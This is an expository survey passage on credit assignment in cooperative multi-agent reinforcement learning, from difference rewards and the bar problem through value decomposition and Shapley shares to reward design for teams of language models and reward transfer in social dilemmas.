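The subtraction also reduces noise. When another agent's behaviour changes, both terms of D_i change, and the part of the change that doesn't depend on agent i cancels. If G is a sum of independent contributions, everything except agent i's own contribution cancels, so an agent in the earlier team of 100 would need 32 trials of each action instead of 3,200. When agents affect one another's contributions, some noise remains.

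### The bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer compared the difference reward with two alternatives, equal shares and the shared reward, on the bar problem with 168 agents and seven nights. When all nights count equally, a night with x visitors produces a total enjoyment of x·e^(−x/6), which peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors. G is the sum of these totals over the week.

There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold over the seven nights. If they divide evenly, 24 come each night and G is about 3.1. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The crowded night adds almost nothing to G, but the total rises to about 13.2.

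Suppose the agents are evenly divided and one of them considers moving to another night, which would then have 25 visitors.

| Reward | If the agent stays | If it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's enjoyment | 0.0183 | 0.0155 |
| Shared reward, G | 3.0770 | 3.0831 |
| Difference reward, D_i | −0.0581 | −0.0520 |

The difference reward is negative in both cases because the bar would be better off without the agent. It is less negative after the move because an extra visitor does less harm on a more crowded night. The agent therefore has a reason to move, and G rises by the same 0.0061 as D_i. As more agents follow, the crowd gathers on one night and the other nights improve as they become less crowded.

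Equal shares have the opposite effect. An agent's share on a night with x visitors is e^(−x/6), so each agent always prefers the emptiest night, and the even split is an equilibrium. If every agent chose a night at random, attendance would be uneven and G would average about 3.5. Agents that learned to spread out evenly would lower it to 3.1. In the experiments, G fell under equal shares in this version too.

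Each agent in these experiments kept seven estimates, one for each night. After attending a night, it moved that night's estimate towards the reward it received. It chose nights with higher estimates more often, and its choices became less random over time. Wolpert and Tumer used the same learning settings for all three rewards and averaged the results over 50 runs.

Agents reached the best arrangement under both the shared reward and the difference reward, but much faster under the difference reward. With equally weighted nights, the difference reward took fewer than about 220 weeks, less than a thirtieth of the time under the shared reward. When only one night had any value, it took about a fifth as long as the shared reward. Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents in that version. The shared reward worked well in small groups and worse in larger ones, while group size affected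 the difference reward much less.

Wolpert and Tumer calculated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as G when attendance was even, although their formula gives about 23 for 168 agents. An agent also needs less information to calculate its difference reward, D_i, because D_i depends only on the attendance on the agent's own night, while G depends on the attendance on all seven.

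### Routing around Braess's paradox

The same subtraction would fix Braess's road network. Let G be minus the total travel time. Removing a driver would save the group that driver's own journey time plus the delay the driver causes to others, so D_i is minus that sum. Drivers who minimised this sum would stop switching to the shortcut once 500 of them used it, which is the best arrangement. A toll equal to the delay each driver causes would have the same effect.

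*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) tested the idea on simulated data networks of 5 to 18 routers. In the conventional method, each router knew the current loads perfectly and sent its packets along the lowest-cost path for those packets. In the alternative, each router learned from an approximate difference reward, defined as the total cost of all traffic minus what that cost would have been without any traffic to the same destination. The router predicted the reward for each choice from the most similar situation in its memory.

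In one network, a new link gave packets a shortcut. The table shows the average cost per packet.

| Load | Cheapest path, no link | Cheapest path, with link | Difference reward, no link | Difference reward, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

At light loads, the link lowered costs under both methods. At a load of 3, it raised costs under the conventional method and lowered them under the difference reward. At a load of 4, it raised costs under both, but much less under the difference reward.

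Wolpert and Tumer report results for 26 combinations of network, load and cost function. New links raised the average cost in 18 of them under the conventional method, by up to 31%, and in five under the difference reward, by at most about 7%. With the new links in place, the average cost was up to 32% higher under the conventional method than under the difference reward.

In half of the routing decisions behind these results, an exact calculation that used every router's load replaced the learner's choice. Wolpert and Tumer did this to imitate a better learning algorithm than their very simple one. Without the calculation, the learners did about as well as the conventional method in the network above and worse than it in the largest network. The experiments are good evidence that the difference reward was the right quantity to maximise, but weaker evidence that routers could learn to maximise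 it by themselves.

### Choosing the default action

The proof of alignment works for any default action, but the amount of noise depends on which one the designer picks. In the earlier example G = z_1 × z_2, agent 1's difference reward with default c is

D_1 = (z_1 − c) × z_2.

Suppose agent 1 normally chooses numbers between 9 and 11. With a default of 0, its reward is between 9 and 11 times agent 2's number, so agent 2's changes dominate it. With a default of 10, the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so agent 2's changes affect the reward at most about a tenth as much. Agent 1's own effect on the reward is the same in both cases. Wolpert and Tumer say that the default can affect performance, but that over a wide range of defaults it does not determine whether the difference reward outperforms the shared reward.

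Removing the agent can be a poor default counterfactual. In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Colby and Tumer (2012) had simulated agents spread out across a plane, with G as the average distance from each agent to its nearest teammate. They argue that removing any agent increases this average, because the others have fewer neighbours. The agents would then have to learn from small variations in a reward that always had the same sign. Colby and Tumer instead replaced the missing agent's distance with a fixed one.

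A more systematic choice is to compare the agent's action with its average action. If agent i chooses action b with probability π_i(b), its reward is

A_i(z) = G(z) − Σ_b π_i(b) G(b, z_-i).

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this the aristocrat utility and reports that, under mild approximations, it is the most learnable reward of the form G minus a term that depends only on the other agents. Part of the explanation is that, for any given actions of the others, subtracting the average of G over the agent's own actions minimizes the mean square of the agent's possible rewards.

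In the bar with an even split, an agent that chose among the seven nights at random would have an aristocrat utility of about −0.0052 for staying and +0.0009 for moving. The aristocrat utility is positive for actions better than the agent's average and negative for worse ones, whereas the wonderful life utility was negative on every night.

This improvement requires more calculation because the aristocrat utility needs a value of G for every action the agent could have taken. In the bar problem, that means calculating seven values and knowing the attendance on every night. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* presents the wonderful life utility as an alternative that avoids averaging over the agent's actions.

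### Coevolving teams

Colby and Tumer tested difference rewards in cooperative coevolution, with neural networks as the candidates and teams of 10 to 100 agents. They used the spreading task and a rover task. As in Agogino and Tumer's rover task, only the closest observation of each point counted. A rover that was not the closest to any point had a difference reward of zero, because removing it would not have changed the team's reward.

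Three methods based on the difference reward all did better than the shared reward on both tasks. The difference reward alone improved the team's result by up to 50%, and the best method improved it by up to 75%. The best method's advantage grew with team size.

Colby and Tumer designed that method to counter relative overgeneralization, which the difference reward alone cannot fix. In the climb game, subtracting a term that depends only on the partner changes the averages of all three actions by the same amount, so action a still looks worse than c. They therefore saved the best team found so far and scored each candidate twice, once with its current partners and once as a replacement in that team. Each test counted for half of the candidate's final score.

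In the spreading task, lenience helped teams of 100 but made almost no difference to teams of ten. Colby and Tumer suggest that lenience and difference rewards work similarly, since both make a candidate's score depend less on poor partners. In the climb game, however, only lenience can change which action looks best, so the two are not interchangeable.

### Counterfactual baselines for neural networks

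In a complex game, a designer may have no formula for the long-run result of an action that nobody took. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which learns to estimate it. During training, a single network called a central critic has access to all the agents' actions and estimates Q(s, z), the team's long-run reward after joint action z in state s. Each agent then learns from

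Q(s, z) − Σ_b π_i(b) Q(s, b, z_-i).

This is the aristocrat utility with the critic's estimate in place of G. The agents need the critic only during training, so they can act separately afterwards.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces COMA's baseline, the term it subtracts, to difference rewards and explains that this baseline does not bias the gradient because it does not depend on the agent's own action. The policy gradient multiplies the baseline by the sum of the gradients of all the action probabilities. Those probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The baseline can therefore reduce noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

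In every battle scenario tested in the strategy game StarCraft, COMA won more often than agents that learned independently. It also learned faster, and performed better by the end of training, than a version with a central critic for joint actions but no counterfactual baseline. This second comparison shows that the gain did not come from the central critic alone.

Training with COMA was also more stable than with a simpler central critic, which the paper attributes to gradients that shrink as an agent settles on one action. When an agent almost always takes the same action, the difference between that action's result and the agent's average result is close to zero. As a result, an agent that has settled on a poor action also gets little signal from repeating it.

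*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) proposed Dr.Reinforce for cases where the designer knows the reward function. It modifies REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow it. Dr.Reinforce replaces the team rewards with the aristocrat utility at each step, summed over the rest of the episode with later steps counting for less. It doesn't need a critic to estimate the long-run results of actions that nobody took.

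This saving has a drawback in tasks where an action matters mainly for its later effects. The aristocrat utility averages zero over the agent's own choices in every state. If that average weights actions by the agent's current policy, every later term in the sum has an expected value of zero, regardless of what the agent did earlier. On average, an action then earns credit only for its effect on the team's reward in the same step.

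In Harvest, an agent that left an apple to let a patch regrow would lose a point now and, on average, get no credit for the later apples. COMA avoids this in principle because its critic estimates long-run reward and COMA subtracts the average only at the step where the agent acts. This requires the critic to be accurate about actions that the agents rarely take.

### When the other agents react

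To compute the wonderful life utility, a designer needs to know G and what every agent did, but not how the agents would have behaved if one of them had acted differently. Wolpert and colleagues call this a crucial strength because it avoids simulating a different history. But the resulting counterfactual may be impossible in practice, and the reward can then be seriously wrong.

They showed this with a version of the bar problem in which each leader has two followers who always attend the same night as the leader. Suppose there are two nights, 0 and 1, and the team earns 1 when all three attend on night 1 and nothing when all three attend on night 0. G is also defined for combinations that never occur. Let it be 2 when the leader attends on night 0 and the followers attend on night 1.

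If the default is night 0 for the leader alone, choosing night 1 earns the leader 1 − 2 = −1, while choosing night 0 earns 0. The leader learns to choose night 0, which is worse for the team. If the default also moves the followers, night 1 earns 1 − 0 = 1, and the leader learns to choose night 1.

The proof of alignment works only when the second term does not depend on the agent's own action. Here it does, because the followers' actions depend on the leader's. The remedy is to reset everything the agent influences, which Wolpert and Tumer call its effect set.

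A designer may not know this set in advance, so it was estimated from the agents' behaviour. Followers were first assigned to leaders at random, and in the hardest version of the problem G started low and fell further. After 500 weeks, an algorithm grouped the agents whose attendance was most closely correlated, and performance quickly rose to the best possible level. Correlation identified the right agents because the followers copied their leaders exactly. It would be less reliable if several agents changed together for some other reason.

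Teammates' exploration can also distort a counterfactual. *Adaptive Team Cooperative Co-Evolution for a Multi-Rover Distribution Problem* (Fontbonne, Maudet and Bredeche, 2023) describes a remedy called CLEAN rewards. The agents carry out only their normal actions, and a model of the reward function calculates what each agent would have earned for the team by trying something else, so no agent's exploration disturbs the others.

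This could help in the bridge task, where random exploration hid the danger of everyone crossing. If all seven agents normally crossed, the calculation would show each agent that staying behind would raise the team's reward from 0 to 1. But if all seven acted on that result at once, nobody would cross and the reward would still be 0, so the agents would also need to change one at a time.

### Shared work and joint work

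Difference rewards suit tasks in which agents can duplicate one another's work. When the two rovers at the crater photograph the same four rocks, each has a difference reward of 0, because the other would have photographed all four anyway. If one rover returns to the three rocks on its own side, its difference reward rises to 3 and the team reward G rises from 4 to 7.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) points out that game theorists use the same reward, which they call marginal contribution, when they study how poor an equilibrium can be. When G is the total value of the items the team covers, an agent's reward is the total value of the items that it alone covers.

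In such tasks, every equilibrium under difference rewards achieves at least half of the best possible G. Let z be an equilibrium and y the best joint action. Suppose each agent could add its part of y to what the team already covers in z. The result would be at least as good as y. Agent i's addition would be worth at most D_i(y_i, z_-i), which is what y_i would be worth if agent i's current action were not there to overlap with it. At an equilibrium this is no more than D_i(z), since otherwise agent i would switch. The rewards D_i(z) add up to at most G(z), because no two agents receive credit for the same item. Therefore

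G(y) ≤ G(z) + Σ_i D_i(z) ≤ 2G(z).

A team can end up with half the reward it could earn. Suppose rover A can photograph either of two rocks and rover B can photograph only the first. If A photographs the first rock and B stays idle, neither can raise the team reward G by changing its action alone, although together they could photograph both rocks.

This guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an agent contributes less when others have already covered part of the work. It fails when a task needs several agents at once. Fontbonne and colleagues give an example with four rovers and ten points of interest. Eight of the points are worth 1 each if at least one rover visits, and the other two are worth 3 each if at least two rovers visit. The team earns 4 if all the rovers visit different one-rover points, and 6 if they form two pairs that visit different two-rover points.

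A rover that leaves a one-rover point to wait alone at a two-rover point lowers G from 4 to 3, and its difference reward falls from 1 to 0. The reward is aligned with G, but it doesn't indicate that the two-rover point now needs only one more rover. If a point needed ten rovers, nine could be in place and each would still receive a difference reward of 0.

D++ was developed for this problem. Fontbonne and colleagues describe it as adding virtual agents to the calculation, so that a rover receives credit for what it could achieve with partners. With one virtual partner, the waiting rover would complete the visit and the pair would earn 3. Split equally, this would give the rover 1.5, more than the 1 it earned before. The rover would then have a reason to wait, and another could learn to join it.

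In this example, the rover's reward rises while G falls, so adding the virtual partner makes the first step worthwhile but loses alignment. If no real partner arrives, the rover may still learn to wait for one. Fontbonne and colleagues object that D++ requires the designer to know in advance what coordination the task needs, such as how many robots must meet at a particular place.

Their own method changes the behaviour of k robots at random, tests the whole team and keeps the changes unless the score falls, so it uses no counterfactuals. With k = 1, a team that earns 4 can't reach 6, because the first rover to move lowers the score. With k = 2, two rovers can move to the same point together and raise the score to 5, and the other two can then raise it to 6. But the more robots change at once, the harder it is to tell which changes helped. An algorithm therefore adjusts k during training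 according to which values have produced gains, and Fontbonne and colleagues report that it found the group size that suited each task. The drawback is that the team has to try out every change, whereas a difference reward can assess all the agents from a single trial.

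## Can the division of credit be learned?

To calculate an agent's difference reward, a designer needs to know what the team would have earned without that agent. If no formula gives that value, the only evidence is the record of what the agents did and what the team earned. Several methods learn from this record how to divide the credit. Some estimate the team's value by combining one estimate per agent, while others split the reward and train each agent on its share.

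### One estimate per agent

The simplest form of value decomposition is VDN, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Each agent has a neural network that estimates a value Q_i for each of its actions, based on what it has observed. The team's estimated value is the sum

Q_tot(z) = Q_1(z_1) + Q_2(z_2) + … + Q_n(z_n).

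The agents receive only a shared team reward. As in Q-learning, the algorithm compares Q_tot with this reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and adjusts all the networks together to reduce the difference.

Suppose robot A adds 3 to the team's reward by working and robot B adds 1. The team earns 4 when both work, 3 when only A works, 1 when only B works, and 0 when neither does. The robots' estimates can add up to all four totals only if A's estimate is 3 higher for working than for idling, and B's is 1 higher. The algorithm can therefore find each robot's contribution from the totals alone, provided it sees varied combinations of working and idling. If the robots always worked or idled together, it couldn't tell contributions of 3 and 1 from contributions of 2 and 2.

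The sum also makes the best joint action easy to find. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but each agent only has to pick the action with the highest of its own ten estimates.

VDN combines the estimates in the same way in every situation. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe QMIX, which replaces the sum with a small neural network called a mixer. The mixer's weights depend on the state of the whole game, which the algorithm can see during training, but they can't be negative. Q_tot therefore never falls when one agent's estimate rises:

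∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0.

If the agents start from any joint action and switch, one after another, to the action each estimates to be its best, Q_tot cannot fall at any switch. Because this holds for every starting point, the joint action they reach must have the highest Q_tot. Researchers call this condition, in which the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action, Individual-Global-Max. It lets the agents act separately after training, each using only its own network.

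### What the mixers cannot represent

In a given situation, Q_i depends only on agent i's own action, so it is perfectly learnable. Apart from ties, it is also aligned with Q_tot. QMIX can therefore match the true rewards only if the correct ranking of an agent's actions does not depend on what the others are doing at that moment. VDN also requires each action to add the same amount whatever the others do.

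Suppose robot A can push a crate off a ledge or hold it, while robot B can wait below to catch it or go elsewhere. The team earns 8 if B catches the crate and loses 12 if the crate breaks.

| | B catches | B goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes** | 8 | −12 |
| **A holds** | 0 | 0 |

Pushing is better than holding if B is there to catch the crate and worse if B is not, so neither method can represent these rewards exactly. The next table shows each method's closest fit, measured by squared error, when both robots choose at random.

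| Joint action | True reward | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest monotonic mix (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pushes, B catches | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| A pushes, B goes elsewhere | −12 | −7 | −12 |
| A holds, B catches | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| A holds, B goes elsewhere | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Under both methods, A holds the crate while B waits below, and the team earns 0. QMIX gives pushing and holding the same team value when B is ready to catch, but A's own estimate must still be higher for holding because B is sometimes elsewhere. Both columns satisfy the Individual-Global-Max condition, which guarantees that the robots choose the joint action with the highest estimated value, but not that the estimate is right.

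These two robots can recover because, whatever A does, B does at least as well by catching as by not catching. The closest sum ranks pushing above holding once B catches more than 60% of the time, and the closest monotonic mix does so once B catches about 69% of the time. In the climb game, both agents begin by avoiding their part of the best joint action, so their experience shifts away from it.

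The error comes from the form of the mixer, because the true rewards satisfy Individual-Global-Max. Here that condition only requires A's estimate to favour pushing and B's to favour catching. A later method, QPLEX, can represent any values that satisfy the condition. This removes one source of error, but its networks still have to learn accurate values from limited experience.

### Shares that add up to the total

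In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings into explicit shares. Suppose agent A alone would earn 2, agent B alone would earn 0, and the two together would earn 10. They join one at a time, and each receives the amount it adds to the total. If A joins first, A receives 2 and B receives 8. If B joins first, B receives 0 and A receives 10. The Shapley value averages each agent's amounts over the two orders, giving A 6 and B 4. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) applies the same two-order average to pairs of agents run by language models.

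For n agents, let v(S) be what a group S would earn by itself. Agent i's share is then

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that does not include agent i. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive: equal contributors receive equal shares, an agent that adds nothing receives nothing, and the shares add up to the total.

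The difference rewards in the same example would be 10 − 0 = 10 for A and 10 − 2 = 8 for B. Their sum, 18, exceeds the team's reward of 10. That would matter if the designer had to divide the 10 between the agents, but training signals don't have to add up to the team's reward.

Shares that add up to G may not be aligned with it. With two agents, A's Shapley value is

φ_A = ½ [ G + v(A) − v(B) ].

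A's behaviour cannot change v(B), but it can change both G and v(A). Suppose A finds a behaviour that earns 7 alone but only 8 with B. G falls from 10 to 8, yet A's share rises from 6 to (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. A's difference reward would have fallen from 10 to 8.

An equal split also adds up to G and stays aligned with it, but it is as hard to learn from as the shared reward.

Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute because they require a value for every possible group of agents. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 agents can form more than a million, so practical methods use approximations.

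### Redistributing reward over time and agents

If the reward arrives only at the end of an episode, a method has to work out which steps mattered as well as which agents. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes TAR², in which a neural network scores each agent's action at each step, taking into account how the episode ended. A separate calculation turns the scores into weights. The weights w_t of the steps add up to 1, and so do the weights w_i,t of the agents at each step. If the team earns R in the episode, agent i receives

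r_i,t = w_t × w_i,t × R

at step t. If R is 10, a step with a weight of 0.3 receives 3, and an agent with two thirds of the credit for that step receives 2. The rewards add up to 10 even if the network's scores are poor.

The paper tests TAR² with multi-agent PPO on three scenarios in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, and three in SMAClite, a lighter version of a StarCraft benchmark. In all six, TAR² led to higher rewards than the other redistribution methods, including an equal split and a method based on Shapley values. The equal split stopped improving early. Learning became unstable without the step that makes the rewards add up to R. The paper reports reward curves but no win rates, so it is hard to judge how much better the teams played.

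The paper also claims that TAR² preserves the best joint behaviour, because its rewards are a form of potential-based shaping. This technique adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agents move from state s to state s′, and earlier theorems show that such bonuses leave the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. Those theorems require Φ to depend only on the state, but in the proof for an early version of TAR², Φ also depends on the reward for the whole episode and on the learned weights.

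A second argument in the same version shows that agent i's total is the team's reward multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. If that factor varies between episodes, the agent's total can rank the options differently from the team's reward. Suppose one way of playing earns the team 10 and gives agent A a tenth of the credit, while another earns the team 8 and gives A half. A receives 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so it learns the behaviour that is worse for the team. Even if the original team reward is added to A's share, as in one of the paper's formulas, A still receives more for the worse behaviour (12) than for the better one (11). The case for TAR² therefore rests on its experimental results.

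A designer can also have a language model divide the credit. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, LLM-MCA, which gives a fixed model a description of the task and the record of an episode. The model returns a number for each agent at each time step. The agents need the model only during training.

### Individual rewards as a temporary aid

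Individual rewards can conflict with the team objective and still teach useful skills early on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep this benefit while avoiding the conflict. In their method, IRAT, each agent learns two policies. The individual policy learns from frequent individual rewards and chooses the actions during training. The team policy learns from the rarer team rewards in the same episodes, with a correction because the individual policy chose the actions.

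Training penalises differences between the two policies. Early on, the penalties mainly pull the team policy towards the individual one, so that it picks up basic skills. Later, they mainly pull the individual policy towards the team policy, so that the agents explore where team rewards are more likely. After training, the agents use only the team policy.

In one test, the team and individual rewards conflicted directly. Three agents earned a team reward of 20 if they all reached a landmark at the same time, but the landmark was smaller than the agents, so they had to collide, which the individual rewards discouraged. Agents that learned only from individual rewards became less likely to succeed as training went on, while IRAT earned far more team reward than the six methods it was compared with.

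The football experiment shows the same problem in a more complex game. Four players faced a hand-programmed team, and the team reward was 1 for each goal. The individual rewards encouraged good passes, sensible shots, possession of the ball and staying onside. At first, players that learned only from individual rewards scored far more goals than those that learned only from the team reward, but their scoring began to fall after about 15 million steps. Wang and colleagues infer that these players had learned to earn more from the individual rewards, which were not fully consistent with scoring goals.

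With IRAT, the team averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. By the end of training, at 50 million steps, players that had learned only from the team reward scored about as many goals as those trained with IRAT. IRAT's use of individual rewards therefore made learning much faster without clearly improving the final result. Adding the individual and team rewards led to a lower final score than either IRAT or the team reward alone. These results come from four training runs per method.

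### How far a shared reward can go

Training with the team reward alone has also worked well in other tasks. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022) used PPO with a shared reward to train teams on simple movement tasks, StarCraft battles, football and the card game Hanabi. With little tuning, PPO often matched or beat more specialised methods, including QMIX, in both final performance and the amount of experience needed.

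Multi-agent PPO estimates the reward the team would normally earn from the current situation and subtracts this estimate from the reward the team actually earns. This reduces noise but does not separate one agent's contribution from another's, because the estimate does not depend on the actions chosen. PPO also averages each update over a large batch of experience, which may be enough to make an agent's own effect visible in a team of moderate size.

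PPO with a shared reward did well on these benchmarks, so a new method should have to beat a well-tuned shared-reward learner. An advantage over a weak one may have little to do with how credit is divided. PPO with a shared reward is not always enough, though, since it failed in the bridge task.

### Training language models as a team

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to teams of large language models. One copy of a model may plan while others search for information or write, and the team usually earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) compiles 84 works on such teams and related topics, of which 51 had a classifiable reward. These included fifteen that mixed several kinds of reward, ten that used a shared reward, seven that rewarded the way the team divided and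 combined its work, and four that used individual rewards. Only one of the 84 explicitly estimated what would have happened without a particular message. Zhang selected the works by hand, so these numbers do not measure how common each approach is in the field.

Many of these systems build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces each one according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to teams as MAGRPO. For attempt g in a group of N attempts, every agent learns from the same number,

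A_g = R_g − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)/N,

where R_g is the team's reward. If one agent writes an excellent text and its partner a poor one, both receive the same credit. Liu and colleagues avoided central critics and QMIX-style mixers because these do not scale well to language models, where each possible response is a separate action.

Two small models trained with a shared reward learned to write a short and a long summary of the same post. The pair reached 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for a single untrained model and at most 23.2% for untrained pairs. On a second task, writing the introduction to a scientific paper from its abstract, the trained pair reached 93.1% and the best untrained pair 87.7%. Training with a shared reward clearly worked for these pairs, but no trained team in these writing comparisons learned from a different reward, so the results do not show whether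 sharing it was the best choice. The reward was also a rough measure of quality, based on length, overlapping vocabulary and the number of transition words.

Group averages can mislead when a team works over several turns, because the attempts have usually diverged by the second turn and an agent's responses may answer different prompts. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) therefore gives each agent its own reward and compares responses separately for each agent and turn. It reports 96.0% to 99.5% accuracy on planning tasks, compared with 14% to 47% for a single model trained by reinforcement learning. This comparison changes the number of agents as well as the reward and the grouping, so it does not isolate the effect of individual credit.

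### Lazy language models

A shared outcome reward can make one language model in a team almost irrelevant. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors the solution to a mathematical problem while another carries out the reasoning. The agents take turns, and ReMA gives every turn the same final reward. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, before training and 74.4% afterwards.

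To find out why, the researchers measured how much each turn affected the next. They blocked the model's access to one turn and recorded how much its predictions for the following turn changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's influence grew. The reasoning agent often returned a blank response or copied what the planning agent had written.

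Zhang and colleagues attribute this laziness partly to the training formula, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one after two turns and the other after four. Each turn gets a weight of one half in the shorter attempt and one quarter in the longer one. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so the successful ones received extra reinforcement.

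The paper claims that the formula also favours shorter attempts when the answer is wrong, but its theorem implies the opposite. Each turn of a short attempt gets a larger weight, so the penalty for failure is larger too. The proposed bias therefore explains laziness only to the extent that lazy attempts succeed.

The researchers' alternative, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by the number of turns. It gives each turn credit for its influence on the next, averaged over turns with similar meaning in other attempts. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart, and rewards the agent if doing so makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table shows average scores on seven sets of mathematical problems.

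| System | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Pair with shared outcome reward (ReMA) | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Pair trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Dr. MAMR scored 6.5 points higher than the shared outcome reward with the smaller model and 5.3 points higher with the larger one. The pair did worse than a single trained agent under the shared reward but better than one under Dr. MAMR. Some of the gain comes from very small tests. With the smaller model, 2.7 of the 6.5 points come from two more correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2024 and five more out of 40 on AMC 2023.

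Zhang and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one at a time and tested the smaller model on four of the seven sets. The full method averaged 50.0. The average fell to 43.6 without the influence credit, 45.0 with the division by turns restored, and 47.2 without the restarts. The influence credit therefore appears to matter most. Zhang and colleagues call it "Shapley-inspired", but it measures only how strongly a turn changes the next one, not how much it contributes to the team, and a misleading turn can change the next one just as a helpful turn can. The final outcome remains part of the signal, which gives the agents a reason to avoid influence that leads to wrong answers.

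### Credit for planners and workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a measure that depends directly on the team's result. Its method, SHARP, trains a planner, which breaks a question into smaller tasks, and workers, which search for the answers. The planner and workers are copies of one model with different instructions. Each agent's reward combines the shared outcome, a credit for its own contribution and a score for using tools correctly.

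The paper describes the credit as an approximation to the Shapley value, but a worker's credit is a difference reward based on whether the team's final answer is correct. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so this part of the reward penalises the planner no more for a harmful worker than for a useless one.

SHARP estimates the result without a worker by hiding that worker's part of the record and leaving the other agents' actions unchanged. If a later worker built on the hidden worker's findings, that later work stays in the record, so the hidden worker may get too little credit. The same difficulty arose with the leader and its followers in the bar problem.

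After training, 13.0% of the workers' calls had positive credit, 4.4% had negative credit, and the other 83% or so had none. The paper suggests that many of these zero-credit calls were redundant or neutral. Credit is also zero when two workers find the same fact, as with the rovers that photographed the same rocks, and when the answer would be wrong with or without the worker.

On four sets of questions that require several steps of search or reasoning, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar system that trains planner and workers on the shared outcome alone. The gain was largest on MuSiQue (50.76 against 47.00) and almost zero on FRAMES (37.29 against 37.10). Overall, SHARP's average score was about 6% higher than MATPO's. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% over multi-agent systems is larger because it also averages in comparisons with weaker systems.

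On MuSiQue, giving individual credit only to the planner raised the score from 47.00 to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised the score to 48.00. The full method gained 3.76 points, more than twice the sum of these two gains, which suggests that better planning and better searching support each other. However, the starting score is the same as MATPO's, so part of the gain may come from the reward for correct tool use.

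## What can be done when the learners' goals conflict?

Difference rewards and learned credit require one designer who can set every agent's reward. If the two robots at the narrow bridge belong to rival delivery companies, neither company has to accept a reward that serves the other. A solution then has to work with the interests the agents already have. Researchers have tried having agents share part of their rewards, anticipate how others will learn, pay for help, or sign binding contracts.

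### Passing on part of the reward

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with rewards of 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting always gains an agent 1 and costs the other 3. Suppose both agents commit in advance to pass on a fraction t of whatever they earn. A defector then keeps only part of its gain and bears part of the harm, so defecting changes its final reward by

(1 − t) × 1 − t × 3 = 1 − 4t.

This is zero when t is 1/4, so the agents must pass on at least a quarter of their rewards for cooperation to be no worse than defection. The table shows the rewards after both agents pass on a quarter.

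| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 3 |
| **A defects** | A 3, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |

If the agents share exactly a quarter of their rewards, A's reward depends only on what B does, so A can't learn from it which action is better. Cooperating gives a higher reward only if they share more than that. If they share 30%, the advantage is 0.2, which a noisy learner could easily miss. If they share half, it is 1, and each agent's reward is half of G.

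If an act raises one agent's reward by g and lowers the other's by h, the agents must pass on at least g/(g + h) of their rewards to each other to remove the incentive for it. At the bridge, a robot that pushes on while the other gives way saves 10 seconds and delays the other by 15, so the robots would have to share at least 40%.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, worked out how much of its own reward each agent can keep in larger groups while still resolving the dilemma. They call a dilemma resolved when each agent's best choice, whatever the others do, is its part of the joint action with the highest total reward. Cooperating in the game produces a benefit of 3, which is split equally among all the other agents in one version and goes to a single neighbour in another.

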